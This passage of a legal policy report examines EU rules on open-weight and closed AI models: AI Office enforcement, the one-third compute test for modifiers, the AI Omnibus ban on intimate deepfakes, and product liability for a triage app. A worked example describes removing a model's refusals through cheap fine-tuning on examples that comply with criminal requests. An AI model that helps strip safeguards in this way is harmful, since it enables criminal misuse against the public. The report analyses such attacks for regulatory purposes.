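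The AI Office also has few people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. They have to read the answers, test models and keep up with new releases from far larger companies. The AI Office can hire outside experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, but it would struggle to examine every systemic-risk model in depth.

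Virkkunen's defence is that enforcement has begun and covers the right subjects. At a summit in Dublin in October, she listed those subjects as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, and promised "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Requests for information are also a sensible way to start, because the Commission would need solid evidence to defend a fine in court.

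Her defence is more convincing for closed models than for open ones. Asking Cobalt how it monitors use can lead it to improve its logs or block more accounts. Asking Opal the same question would mostly confirm that it can't monitor private copies. To reduce the danger from open models, the AI Office would have to look closely at how developers decide to publish, and we can't yet tell from its reported requests how much attention it pays to that decision.

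### Testing models without the developer's help

The EU can at least test an open model without its developer's permission. The Commission's Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are both testing Chinese open-weight models, according to a Politico article cited in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The research centre runs them on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. Its study also includes leading American and European models.

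A developer is less able to delay or influence such tests than tests run through its own service. The two bodies are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health can try AI tools on mock networks. A hospital could use it to find out what an attacker might do with Opal's model.

These projects are research, not enforcement actions against DeepSeek or anyone else. One Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the research centre's tests. ENISA is testing only a couple of the Chinese models. The results could still help the AI Office decide which models need a formal evaluation, but they will usually arrive after the weights are public.

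### Why a withdrawal can't recall the copies

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and Article 93 uses the same terms for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back, take it out of service or disable it. Cobalt could do both in an afternoon by switching off its servers, which would cut off the triage start-up, the clinics and the criminals at the same time.

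Opal could only delete its upload, close any hosted service and ask everyone to stop using the model. Its licence lets anyone share the model, so Opal may have no copyright claim against a stranger who uploads it again. Article 93 applies to model providers, so the Commission would need other powers to act against hosting sites. It is unclear whether a withdrawn model counts as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, and that law would be little help against a site with no connection to the EU or against people who pass copies to each other directly.

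A withdrawal would still make the model harder to find, and large companies would probably stop using it because their customers and insurers would object. But it would work best on the least dangerous users. The start-up would have a strong reason to change models, while the criminals and the man with the image model would have no reason to.

Even law-abiding companies might not know they had a copy. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. It compared them to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after an official warning in 2012, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars of public money. Open-weight models are harder to locate than Huawei's equipment, which stood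 in known buildings, because an app's users often can't tell which model it contains.

### Reaching developers outside the EU

The Commission has the most influence over foreign developers with property or customers in the EU. It can collect a fine from a company's bank accounts and other property there, and a company with many European customers will usually pay to keep them. Courts in China or the United States are unlikely to collect the fine on the Commission's behalf. If a developer has no office, customers or property in Europe, the main consequence of ignoring a fine is that it may never be able to do business there.

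People in Europe can keep using an open-weight model after its developer has left, whereas they can use a closed model only while its developer keeps providing it to them. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company had argued that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores at about the same time, but people in Italy could still download the company's model weights.

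A foreign provider of a systemic-risk model must appoint an EU representative, but this only partly solves the enforcement problem, because Article 101 provides for fines on model providers, not on their representatives. If the representative resigns because the provider is breaking the rules, the AI Office also loses its contact.

Some developers may prefer to exclude EU users. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, grants no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, although they may use other companies' products that contain the models. This protects Meta more than it protects Europeans, because nothing in the files prevents people in the EU from running the models.

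The Commission has more practical influence over businesses inside the EU than over developers outside it. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for European customers, and start-ups that build on those models, have offices, revenue and contracts at stake. They can switch off their own copies of a dangerous model even if its original developer never responds to the Commission.

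## Who is responsible when someone else modifies or builds on an open model?

A developer remains the provider of the model it released, and a company that builds a product on that model is the provider of the product. Someone who only retrains the model usually has no duties as a model provider, because the European Commission normally expects modifiers to take on those duties only if they used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than that. The AI Omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, but the ban may not apply to anyone in the Opal version of the intimate-images case.

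### The one-third test

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes this if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the effect on the model as the core test and the compute figure as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer and says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of that compute. Neither document binds the courts, so a judge could still treat someone as a provider if their modification used much less compute but made the model far more capable.

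If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it isn't, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The table assumes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is in the systemic-risk tier and that Opal's language model is not.

| Original model | Training compute | One-third threshold | Fallback threshold |
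|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Opal's language model | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fallback threshold is usually lower than the one based on the original model's training compute, and for Opal's model it is about 70 times lower. A modifier therefore benefits from knowing the original's training compute, which Opal doesn't have to document if it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

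The test applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that if Opal retrains its own model, the Commission still considers it the same model, however much computing Opal uses. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive changes by one outsider add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. With open models, successive changes often come from different people. Ten people could each retrain the previous person's version without any of them coming near the one-third threshold. Someone who merges the weights of two existing models may do no training at all.

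### A worked example

To reach the one-third threshold for Llama 3.1 405B, a modifier would have to train it on about 5.2 trillion more tokens. Suppose someone instead trains it on 10 million tokens of examples in which an assistant complies with criminal requests. By the formula used earlier for training compute, this takes:

6 × 405 billion parameters × 10 million tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/500,000 of the threshold, yet it could be enough to make a model that refuses most criminal requests refuse very few. Much heavier retraining would also stay below the threshold. The longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own filtered models used about 300 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training.

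The Commission's first draft would also have missed this example. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the draft set a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is still more than 100 times too high to cover the example.

The core test might not help either, because a modifier could argue that the original model was already able to write ransomware and that removing its refusals added no capability. This argument is weaker for a systemic-risk model, because a change in systemic risk also counts and removing refusals plainly makes misuse easier. Below that tier, someone who makes a harmful modification can easily have no duties as a model provider.

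### What a new provider would owe

Even a modifier who passes the threshold takes on fairly few duties. Recital 109 of the AI Act confines them to the modification, and according to the Commission's FAQ, the new provider has to document its changes and the new training data, not the whole model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original developer keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply.

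If the modifier also releases the result as free and open-source, and it stays below the systemic-risk tier, the open-source exemption removes most of the remaining paperwork. If the hobbyist in the intimate-images case had used enough computing power to become a provider, he would have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of the pornographic images he trained on, but Article 53 would not have required him to restore the model's refusals.

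Passing the threshold matters much more for a systemic-risk model because the new provider must then meet the safety duties in Article 55. It is hard to see how anyone could assess the risk of a modification on its own, because the danger comes from combining the original model's capabilities with the modifier's removal of its safeguards.

### Why the Commission counts computing

The Commission chose this compute threshold mainly to avoid discouraging people from adapting existing models. It describes the threshold in its FAQ as deliberately high, so that most developers can fine-tune a model without taking on a provider's duties. Compute is also easy to check. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find the related 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models fairly easy to apply (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

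These are good reasons not to treat every modifier as a provider. A clinic that trains Opal's model on its appointment letters poses little danger, and the AI Office could not supervise the huge number of modified models on public repositories. But the amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification is harmful. A company that uses a lot of computing power to teach a model Estonian may come much closer to the threshold than someone who removes the model's refusals.

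One alternative is to place lighter requirements on all modifiers. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for models in public repositories. The card would list the models a new one is derived from, explain how developers shaped its safety behaviour, and report tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. About three-quarters of the 500 popular models they examined already had some safety information, but this was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content. A hosting site could require the card for any upload, however little computing the modification took. A hobbyist could still lie on the card, but this would give the site a simple reason to remove the model.

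*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which part someone has changed. Based on a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, it proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, retraining would always count as a change to the model, while adding a filter or new instructions would count as a change to the system. This would make it clearer which rules apply to a change, but not whether the change is serious enough to need regulating.

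A third approach is to compare the models' behaviour directly. The modifier or the AI Office could put the same harmful requests to the original and modified models and treat a large fall in refusals as a significant change. This would identify the dangerous modification in the Llama example, and it fits the guidelines' focus on systemic risk. But it would cost more than counting FLOP, and somebody would have to keep the test questions secret so that modifiers couldn't train for them.

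### When a builder becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The triage start-up is the provider of its own app from the start, whereas Article 25 of the AI Act covers companies that take over somebody else's system. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

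If a clinic buys a general chatbot and starts using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the clinic becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it writes no software. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The clinic would have to manage the system's risks, complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) and monitor how the system performs.

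If a clinic turns a chatbot into a high-risk system, the chatbot's original provider is no longer responsible as the provider of that system, but it has to help the clinic comply. Under the AI Omnibus, this help can include technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

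This seems fair to a company that never intended its chatbot for medicine and has no medical evidence to hand over. But a company could also avoid responsibility by excluding high-risk uses in its terms, while doing nothing to prevent them and still benefiting from the resulting sales. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that companies may arrange their roles to meet the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose, and cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000.

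This exclusion is for providers of AI systems, so it would not apply to Opal if it published only weights. Opal would still owe makers of high-risk systems the written agreement required by Article 25(4), which has no similar exclusion. Opal might argue that it never agreed to supply anyone who ignored its warning against medical use, but the wording gives this little support. Opal could also lose its open-source status if it made the warning a binding restriction in the licence, so a statement in the documentation would be safer.

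A model developer may be able to avoid more responsibility by excluding the EU altogether. Freshfields describes a company outside the EU that builds a system on someone else's model and sells that system in the EU. The model's developer is normally still the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that built the system becomes the provider of the model as well as the system. It then has to document a model that it didn't train and may know little about. Cobalt could enforce an exclusion by refusing European customers, but Opal couldn't enforce one against people who already had its weights.

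The high-risk rules won't yet apply when the woman with the heart attack uses the app, so Article 25 won't help her. Even once they do apply, they generally won't cover systems already on the market until the design of those systems changes significantly. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, the start-up would have a reason to keep Opal's old model even after Opal had published a safer one.

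### Private users

The AI Act's exception for personal, non-professional use covers most people who run a downloaded model at home, but posting the results online can make it harder to rely on. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise his policies can't rely on the exception, according to Conventus Law. The Commission published the final guidelines, which are not binding, on 20 July 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026).

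The man in the intimate-images case also shared his pictures, but his former colleague is a private person and he wasn't contributing to a public debate. A prosecutor or regulator could cite *Lindqvist* (2003), a data protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing personal information on the open internet is not a purely personal activity. The man could reply that harassing someone from home is still non-professional. He probably has the better argument under the AI Act, although criminal law has no exception for non-professional activity.

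### What hosting sites have to do

The Digital Services Act protects a hosting site from liability for illegal material that its users upload, as long as the site either doesn't know about the material or acts quickly once it does. The site must give people a way to report such material. EU law bars governments from requiring sites to check everything their users upload.

Sites that make uploads available to the public have further duties, such as suspending users who repeatedly post illegal material, though small companies are exempt from most of these. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, but a repository for AI developers may never reach that size.

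In the intimate-images case, the victim can report the pictures to the social network hosting them as illegal wherever national law prohibits them. The repository hosts the hobbyist's weights, which contain no picture of her, so it has to act on a report only if distributing the weights is itself illegal. That depends largely on whether the AI Omnibus's ban covers them. The repository can still remove the model under its own rules, as many repositories would.

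*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this approach protects women in politics. The team searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and linked 50 members to such material, including about one in six of the women. They found live manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women. Another 22 were named on pages that linked to tools for making such pictures.

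The study argues that the current rules leave victims to find and report the images, and that the strictest duties do not cover the small, often offshore sites that carry most of them. It also criticises the lack of a fixed deadline for removal. New rules in the United States and the United Kingdom set a deadline of 48 hours.

### What the AI Omnibus bans

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban on sexual images. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,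 whichever is higher.

It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by putting a system on the market for that purpose. A provider also breaks it if two conditions are met together:

- The system can foreseeably and reproducibly make such images "without requiring significant technical modification".
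- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Recital 12 of the Omnibus gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Safeguards should match the state of the art and account for foreseeable ways to get around them. Providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a website, may also have to follow up on misuse. The recital's allowance for open-source releases applies only to how a provider corrects misuse afterwards, not to the safeguards it should build in before release.

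### Who breaks the ban in the intimate-images case?

The ban probably doesn't apply to Opal, because it covers systems and Opal published a model. If Opal had added a ready-to-use program for making pictures, it would have published a system and could not have relied on its open-source licence. The outcome would then depend on whether the hobbyist's training was a "significant technical modification", a phrase the Omnibus doesn't define. Collecting several thousand pictures and retraining a model on them sounds significant in ordinary language. If a court agreed, Opal would not be responsible for what the retrained version could do. If the court disagreed because such training has become routine, Opal would have to show that its original safeguards were adequate.

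The same training would almost certainly be too small to make the hobbyist a model provider under the one-third test. Because the two tests have different purposes, a court could still find the change significant under the other one. Opal would then escape the ban, and the hobbyist would have no duties as a model provider.

The hobbyist may escape the ban as well. He trained a model to make pornographic images and removed its refusals, so sexual images of real people were a foreseeable result. But he also uploaded only weights, and under the Act, a product is placed on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. A free product can meet that definition, but a model shared as a hobby may not. If he sold access or advertised paid services alongside the model, he would be much easier to treat as a provider, assuming anyone could identify him.

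The repository didn't develop the model or put it on the market under its own name, so storing the file shouldn't breach the ban. It would be at greater legal risk if it let visitors generate pictures with the model on its own servers, because it would be helping to run a system. Showing the pictures does not by itself make the social network a deployer, according to the draft transparency guidelines that Conventus Law describes.

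Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026) reported in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* that the ban would also cover users who create such images. But the final wording prohibits use only by a "deployer" who sets out to make them. A private person using an app at home is probably not a deployer, but may still have committed a crime. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, making and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

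| Party | Opal version | Cobalt version |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Probably outside the ban, because it published only a model | Probably covered, and needs adequate safeguards |
| Modifier | Probably outside, as a hobbyist who uploaded only weights | Covered, because the customer sells access to a system |
| Model repository | Outside, but has to act on reports of illegal material | Not involved |
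| Man who made the images | Probably outside, but may have committed a crime | The same |

In the Cobalt version, the customer sells access to a system for making sexual images, which is close to what legislators had in mind. Cobalt might argue that it supplied only a model through an API, but under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose, its interface would make the service a system. Cobalt would then have to show that it had checked the training pictures adequately, and act once someone reported the customer. If it ignored the report, it would probably break the ban.

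Openness therefore changes the answer a great deal, even though the ban does not exempt open-source systems. The ban could reasonably be read more broadly, since legislators mentioned open-source releases in the recital and developers could easily avoid the ban if leaving out the interface made it legal to publish a sexual-image generator. But the AI Act distinguishes between models and systems throughout, and courts are usually reluctant to extend a prohibition that carries such large fines. Before the ban took effect, Shultz and colleagues asked the EU to make sure that it covered the misuse of open-weight models.

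The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports. The final guidelines could explain when downloadable weights count as part of a system and how much retraining is "significant".

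## Does EU product liability reach the developer of an open-weight model?

A developer that releases weights as part of its business probably faces product liability if a defect in its model injures someone. A university or a group of volunteers that shares a free and open-source model usually doesn't. The company that turns the model into an app is responsible for the app either way. These rules come from the EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853. No court has applied it yet because it covers only products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

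### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim, not companies or public bodies. Heirs can take over a dead victim's claim, and an insurer that has paid a victim can try to recover the money. The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- Death and personal injury, including psychological harm that medicine recognises.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work.
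- Destruction or corruption of data, unless the victim also uses the data for work.

In the ransomware case, the hospital therefore has no claim for its lost millions, but the patient with the lasting injury has suffered damage that qualifies. In the intimate-images case, the woman's diagnosed depression counts, along with the income she loses because of it. Humiliation and loss of privacy don't count on their own, although other laws may protect her against them.

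The directive doesn't cap compensation or let member states cap it. National law governs how compensation is calculated and whether it covers pain and suffering. A contract can't exclude liability to a victim, so an "as is" clause in Opal's licence doesn't protect it from an injured patient's claim.

### What the claimant must prove

The claimant has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, which uses it could reasonably foresee and whom the product was for. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe, so the triage start-up can't escape liability just by telling patients that its app makes mistakes.

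According to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a court can judge software by how it behaves, without examining the code or comparing it with a better version. The Institute, an independent nonprofit, also cautions that harm alone doesn't prove a defect. All software has errors, and courts will have to decide how many the public should accept. The EU's Court of Justice hasn't settled whether they may weigh a product's risks against its benefits.

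A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. In the situations below, the court must also presume some of the facts the claimant has not proved, though the defendant can rebut each presumption.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
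|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use | The defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

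The last rule matters most for AI because a claimant can rely on the complexity of machine learning without explaining how the particular system works.

Releasing a model openly can make some evidence harder to get and other evidence easier. Cobalt may have to hand over the start-up's logs and Cobalt's own test results. Opal has no logs, and if it qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption, it may never have written the technical file that Cobalt has to keep. A court can order Opal to compile a document from existing evidence, but can't recover records that Opal never made. However, the patient's expert can download the exact model the start-up used and repeat the patient's conversation hundreds of times. The expert may be unable to do this with Cobalt's model, because Cobalt may have replaced it long before the trial.

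The directive's disclosure rules apply only between the parties to a lawsuit. If the patient sues only the start-up, whether she can also get documents from the model's developer depends on national law.

### Are weights software?

The directive counts software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, and lists AI systems as an example. It doesn't define software or mention models separately. It excludes "information", including the contents of e-books and "the mere source code of software".

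Courts will probably treat Opal's weights as software because, unlike an e-book, they cause harm by being run, which is how the directive explains the danger of software. Opal could argue that its weights are only a file of numbers, which does nothing until someone else's program runs it. The European Law Institute notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code, and weights aren't code in the usual sense. But the weights determine nearly everything the finished program does. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* also treats AI models as software. If a model built into a car caused an accident, its developer would be liable alongside the carmaker, unless the model was free and open-source and non-commercial.

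The question may matter less in the triage case because weights can also be a component of the app. The directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product. According to the explanatory memorandum to the German federal government's bill implementing the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a component's maker can be liable even if the component isn't itself a product.

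Arguing that weights aren't software could also backfire on Opal, because the directive's open-source exclusion applies only to software. Without that exclusion, Opal would have to argue that it never placed anything on the market, which again depends on whether it acted commercially.

### Is wrong medical advice a defect?

The triage app harmed the patient by giving her false information. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper. Legal scholars disagree about whether the same rule applies to AI.

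In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), an opinion for the German parliament's legal affairs committee, Humboldt University law professor Gerhard Wagner argues that EU product liability does reach the developer of an open-weight model. However, he would treat a chatbot's medical advice as information, even if it was grossly wrong, so a person whose health it damaged would have no product liability claim. He thinks the concept of a defect is badly suited to balancing freedom of information against personal rights, and prefers to leave that balance to ordinary tort law.

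The European Law Institute distinguishes between displaying information and generating it. If a social media platform shows a user someone's recipe for a horseradish poultice, with a typing error that changes eight minutes to eight hours, the platform has only displayed information. If the platform's AI writes the same recipe from several sources, the AI's own function has caused the injury and the platform can be liable. In another example, close to the triage case, an app wrongly tells a woman with skin cancer not to worry, and the Institute treats the app as a product.

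The directive doesn't cover pure services either, so the Institute suggests asking who uses the software. A court would look at who chose it, decides when to run it, enters the information and checks the result. The clinics chose the triage app, but the patients do the rest, which makes it look like a product that patients use. If a nurse ran the app and passed on its advice, the clinic would provide a service, but the start-up would still have supplied a product to the clinic.

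The Institute has the better argument about triage apps. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, has failed to do so, and a triage app has much the same purpose. Wagner's concern about freedom of information is weak when software tells one patient whether to call an ambulance. Still, the directive excludes information without distinguishing between old and newly generated text, so the Court of Justice could agree with him. The patient would then have no product liability claim against anyone, whether the model was open or closed.

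### When is an open release commercial?

Under Article 2(2), the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that is "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. According to Recital 14, the source code must be openly shared and users must be free to use, change and redistribute the software. The recital doesn't define source code for an AI model, so Opal might have to publish more than weights. A model whose licence forbids commercial use would not qualify for the exemption.

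Putting software on an open repository isn't commercial in itself, and a nonprofit that does so normally falls outside the directive. Supplying the software for a price is commercial. Supplying it in return for personal data is also commercial, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The recitals don't settle the most common case, in which a company gives the weights away and makes its money from hosting, support or other products. The company can point out that nobody pays for the weights and that the recital protects open repositories. It could also argue that, under the words "developed or supplied", non-commercial supply is enough to qualify for the exemption, even if paid staff developed the model as part of its business.

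The argument for liability is stronger. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 26 gives the example of a sponsoring campaign, because supplying a product this way still has "an economic or business character". A company that releases a model to win hosting customers does something similar. If only a direct charge counted, a large company could use a free model to promote its whole business and leave the app's maker to pay for the model's defects. The case is weaker for a company whose researchers publish a small experimental model unrelated to anything it sells.

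The AI Act's monetisation test is more lenient than the one in EU product liability law. A developer can sell optional services alongside free weights and keep its open-source exemptions under the Act, so it can be exempt from paperwork and still be liable for injuries.

| Release | AI Act's open-source exemptions | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers share an open-source model free of charge | Apply | Usually doesn't apply |
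| A company gives away an open-source model and sells optional hosting | Probably apply | Probably applies, but untested |
| A developer charges for the weights | Don't apply | Applies |
| A company publishes weights under a licence with commercial restrictions | Don't apply | Probably applies |
| A nonprofit shares a systemic-risk model without any commercial activity | Don't apply | Usually doesn't apply |

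The last row is the most worrying. The AI Act withdraws its exemptions once a model becomes dangerous enough, but the directive's exclusion doesn't depend on what the software can do. A nonprofit could release one of the most capable models in the world and owe victims nothing under product liability law.

### Control after release

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or consents to a change, or if it can supply updates.

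Cobalt clearly keeps control of its model. If an update in June makes the model worse at recognising heart attacks, Cobalt can't defend itself by proving that the January version worked well. A court would also judge the model by the safety people could expect when the harm occurred, which is the standard the German government describes for manufacturers that still have control at that time.

Opal may still have control over the model after releasing the weights, because the legal definition of control is wider than the ordinary one. Opal can't change anyone's copy, but it can publish a corrected version, and a claimant could argue that this is an ability to supply updates. If Opal learned of a dangerous flaw and did nothing, it might be unable to defend itself by saying it had released the weights months earlier. Opal would have a much better defence if it published a fix that the start-up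 never installed, because the directive's recitals exempt a manufacturer when the owner fails to install a security update. The directive doesn't create a separate duty to publish updates.

Opal's licence causes a second problem because it lets anyone change the model, and a manufacturer that "authorises or consents to" a modification keeps control over it. Read literally, this could make Opal liable for defects that strangers introduce. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component merely by making this technically possible or failing to prohibit it. An open licence goes further because it expressly permits changes, but it does so for everyone in advance, without Opal knowing what they will do. Neither the directive nor its recitals address this situation. A court should probably require consent to a more specific change, since otherwise open-source developers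 would remain responsible for work they had never seen.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whether or not the developer had it. Wagner knows of no manufacturer in Germany that has succeeded with this defence in 40 years. Opal or Cobalt would find it especially hard to use in the triage case, because researchers already know that language models can give confident but wrong medical advice. Cobalt would also have to account for discoveries made after release, for as long as it kept control of the product.

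### Changes by other people

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the new version. Product safety law may define which changes are substantial. If it doesn't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

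This test suits AI better than the Commission's one-third compute test because a change can be substantial even if it takes little computing. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes very little but clearly increases the risk. A careful developer may make the first condition harder to meet, because if Opal's risk assessment predicted that people would remove the refusals, the hobbyist could argue that Opal had foreseen his change. He would probably avoid liability anyway if he shared the modified weights purely as a hobby, since the test also requires commercial supply.

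A commercial modifier can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not change. This is easier for a refurbished washing machine with a new door and an old motor than for a model, because further training can change weights throughout the model. The modifier would probably have to run the original and new versions on the same questions and show that both made the same mistake.

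### Who shares the liability

When a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can sue the component's maker, the product's maker, or both. Each is liable for the full amount. If a court awards the triage patient €300,000 and the start-up has only €50,000, she can collect the rest from the model's developer, provided the developer is liable too. A party that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The maker of the final product can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a small software company that supplied a component, but this doesn't affect the victim's claim.

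A component maker isn't liable if the defect results from the design of the final product or from the final manufacturer's instructions to the component maker. Opal would rely on the first part of this defence if its model recognised heart attacks in ordinary conversation but missed them in the start-up's product because the start-up had instructed it to avoid alarming patients.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Physical goods usually have an importer, but model weights may not, because a developer in California can offer them directly to people in Europe. An authorised representative is anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for the manufacturer, which seems to include a representative appointed under the AI Act. The Act's open-source exemption from appointing one may therefore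 leave a victim with one fewer party to sue.

If the victim can find none of these parties in the EU, a distributor can become liable unless it names, within a month, a responsible party in the EU or the company that supplied it. A model repository will probably argue that it only hosts files and isn't a distributor. An online marketplace can be liable in the same way if it makes consumers think it is supplying the product itself.

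### The triage case, four ways

The patient has a good claim against the start-up in every version, assuming courts treat the app as a product. Pressure in the chest and an aching jaw are well-known signs of a heart attack, and people are entitled to expect a triage app to take these symptoms seriously. She still has to show that earlier treatment would have reduced the damage to her heart, but a court may presume this if it is likely and too difficult for her to prove. The start-up might argue that she chose to stay at home, but she was following the app's advice. National law decides how her choice affects causation.

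| Version | Start-up | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt's closed model | Liable | Liable if the model itself is defective |
| Opal's model, released as part of its business | Liable | Probably liable if the model itself is defective |
| Opal's model, released by a nonprofit with no commercial activity | Liable, including for defects in the model | Not liable |
| Opal's commercially released model, further trained by the start-up | Liable | Probably liable only if the defect was already there |

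The hardest part of a claim against either developer is proving that the model was defective. The public can expect less from a general language model than from a medical app, but Opal and Cobalt can't rely entirely on a warning against medical use, because they could easily foresee that people would ask about their symptoms. To test the model, the patient's expert could give it the patient's exact words without the start-up's instructions. If it usually advises calling an ambulance, the fault probably lies in the app, whereas the claim against both companies is stronger if it usually suggests muscle strain.

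In the non-commercial version, under recital 15, the start-up is responsible for the free component it chose. This is reasonable as long as the start-up has money or insurance. If it goes bankrupt, the patient can't claim compensation from Opal. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for such victims but doesn't require them to.

In the fourth version, the start-up trains the model on 20,000 old conversations from a clinic's advice line. Most of them are about minor injuries, so the model becomes too quick to suggest muscle strain. Opal can run its original weights on the patient's description to prove that the defect arose later. Cobalt would find this defence harder to use if the start-up had trained the model through Cobalt's service, because Cobalt would have made the change itself.

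### Why criminal misuse fits badly

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even when a criminal contributes to the harm. If a hacker exploits a security flaw in a smart lock and a burglar then injures the owner, the lock's maker remains fully liable to the owner. But the claimant must first prove the defect. A product isn't defective merely because it can be used to cause harm, as a kitchen knife can, and in the ransomware case the language model did what its users wanted.

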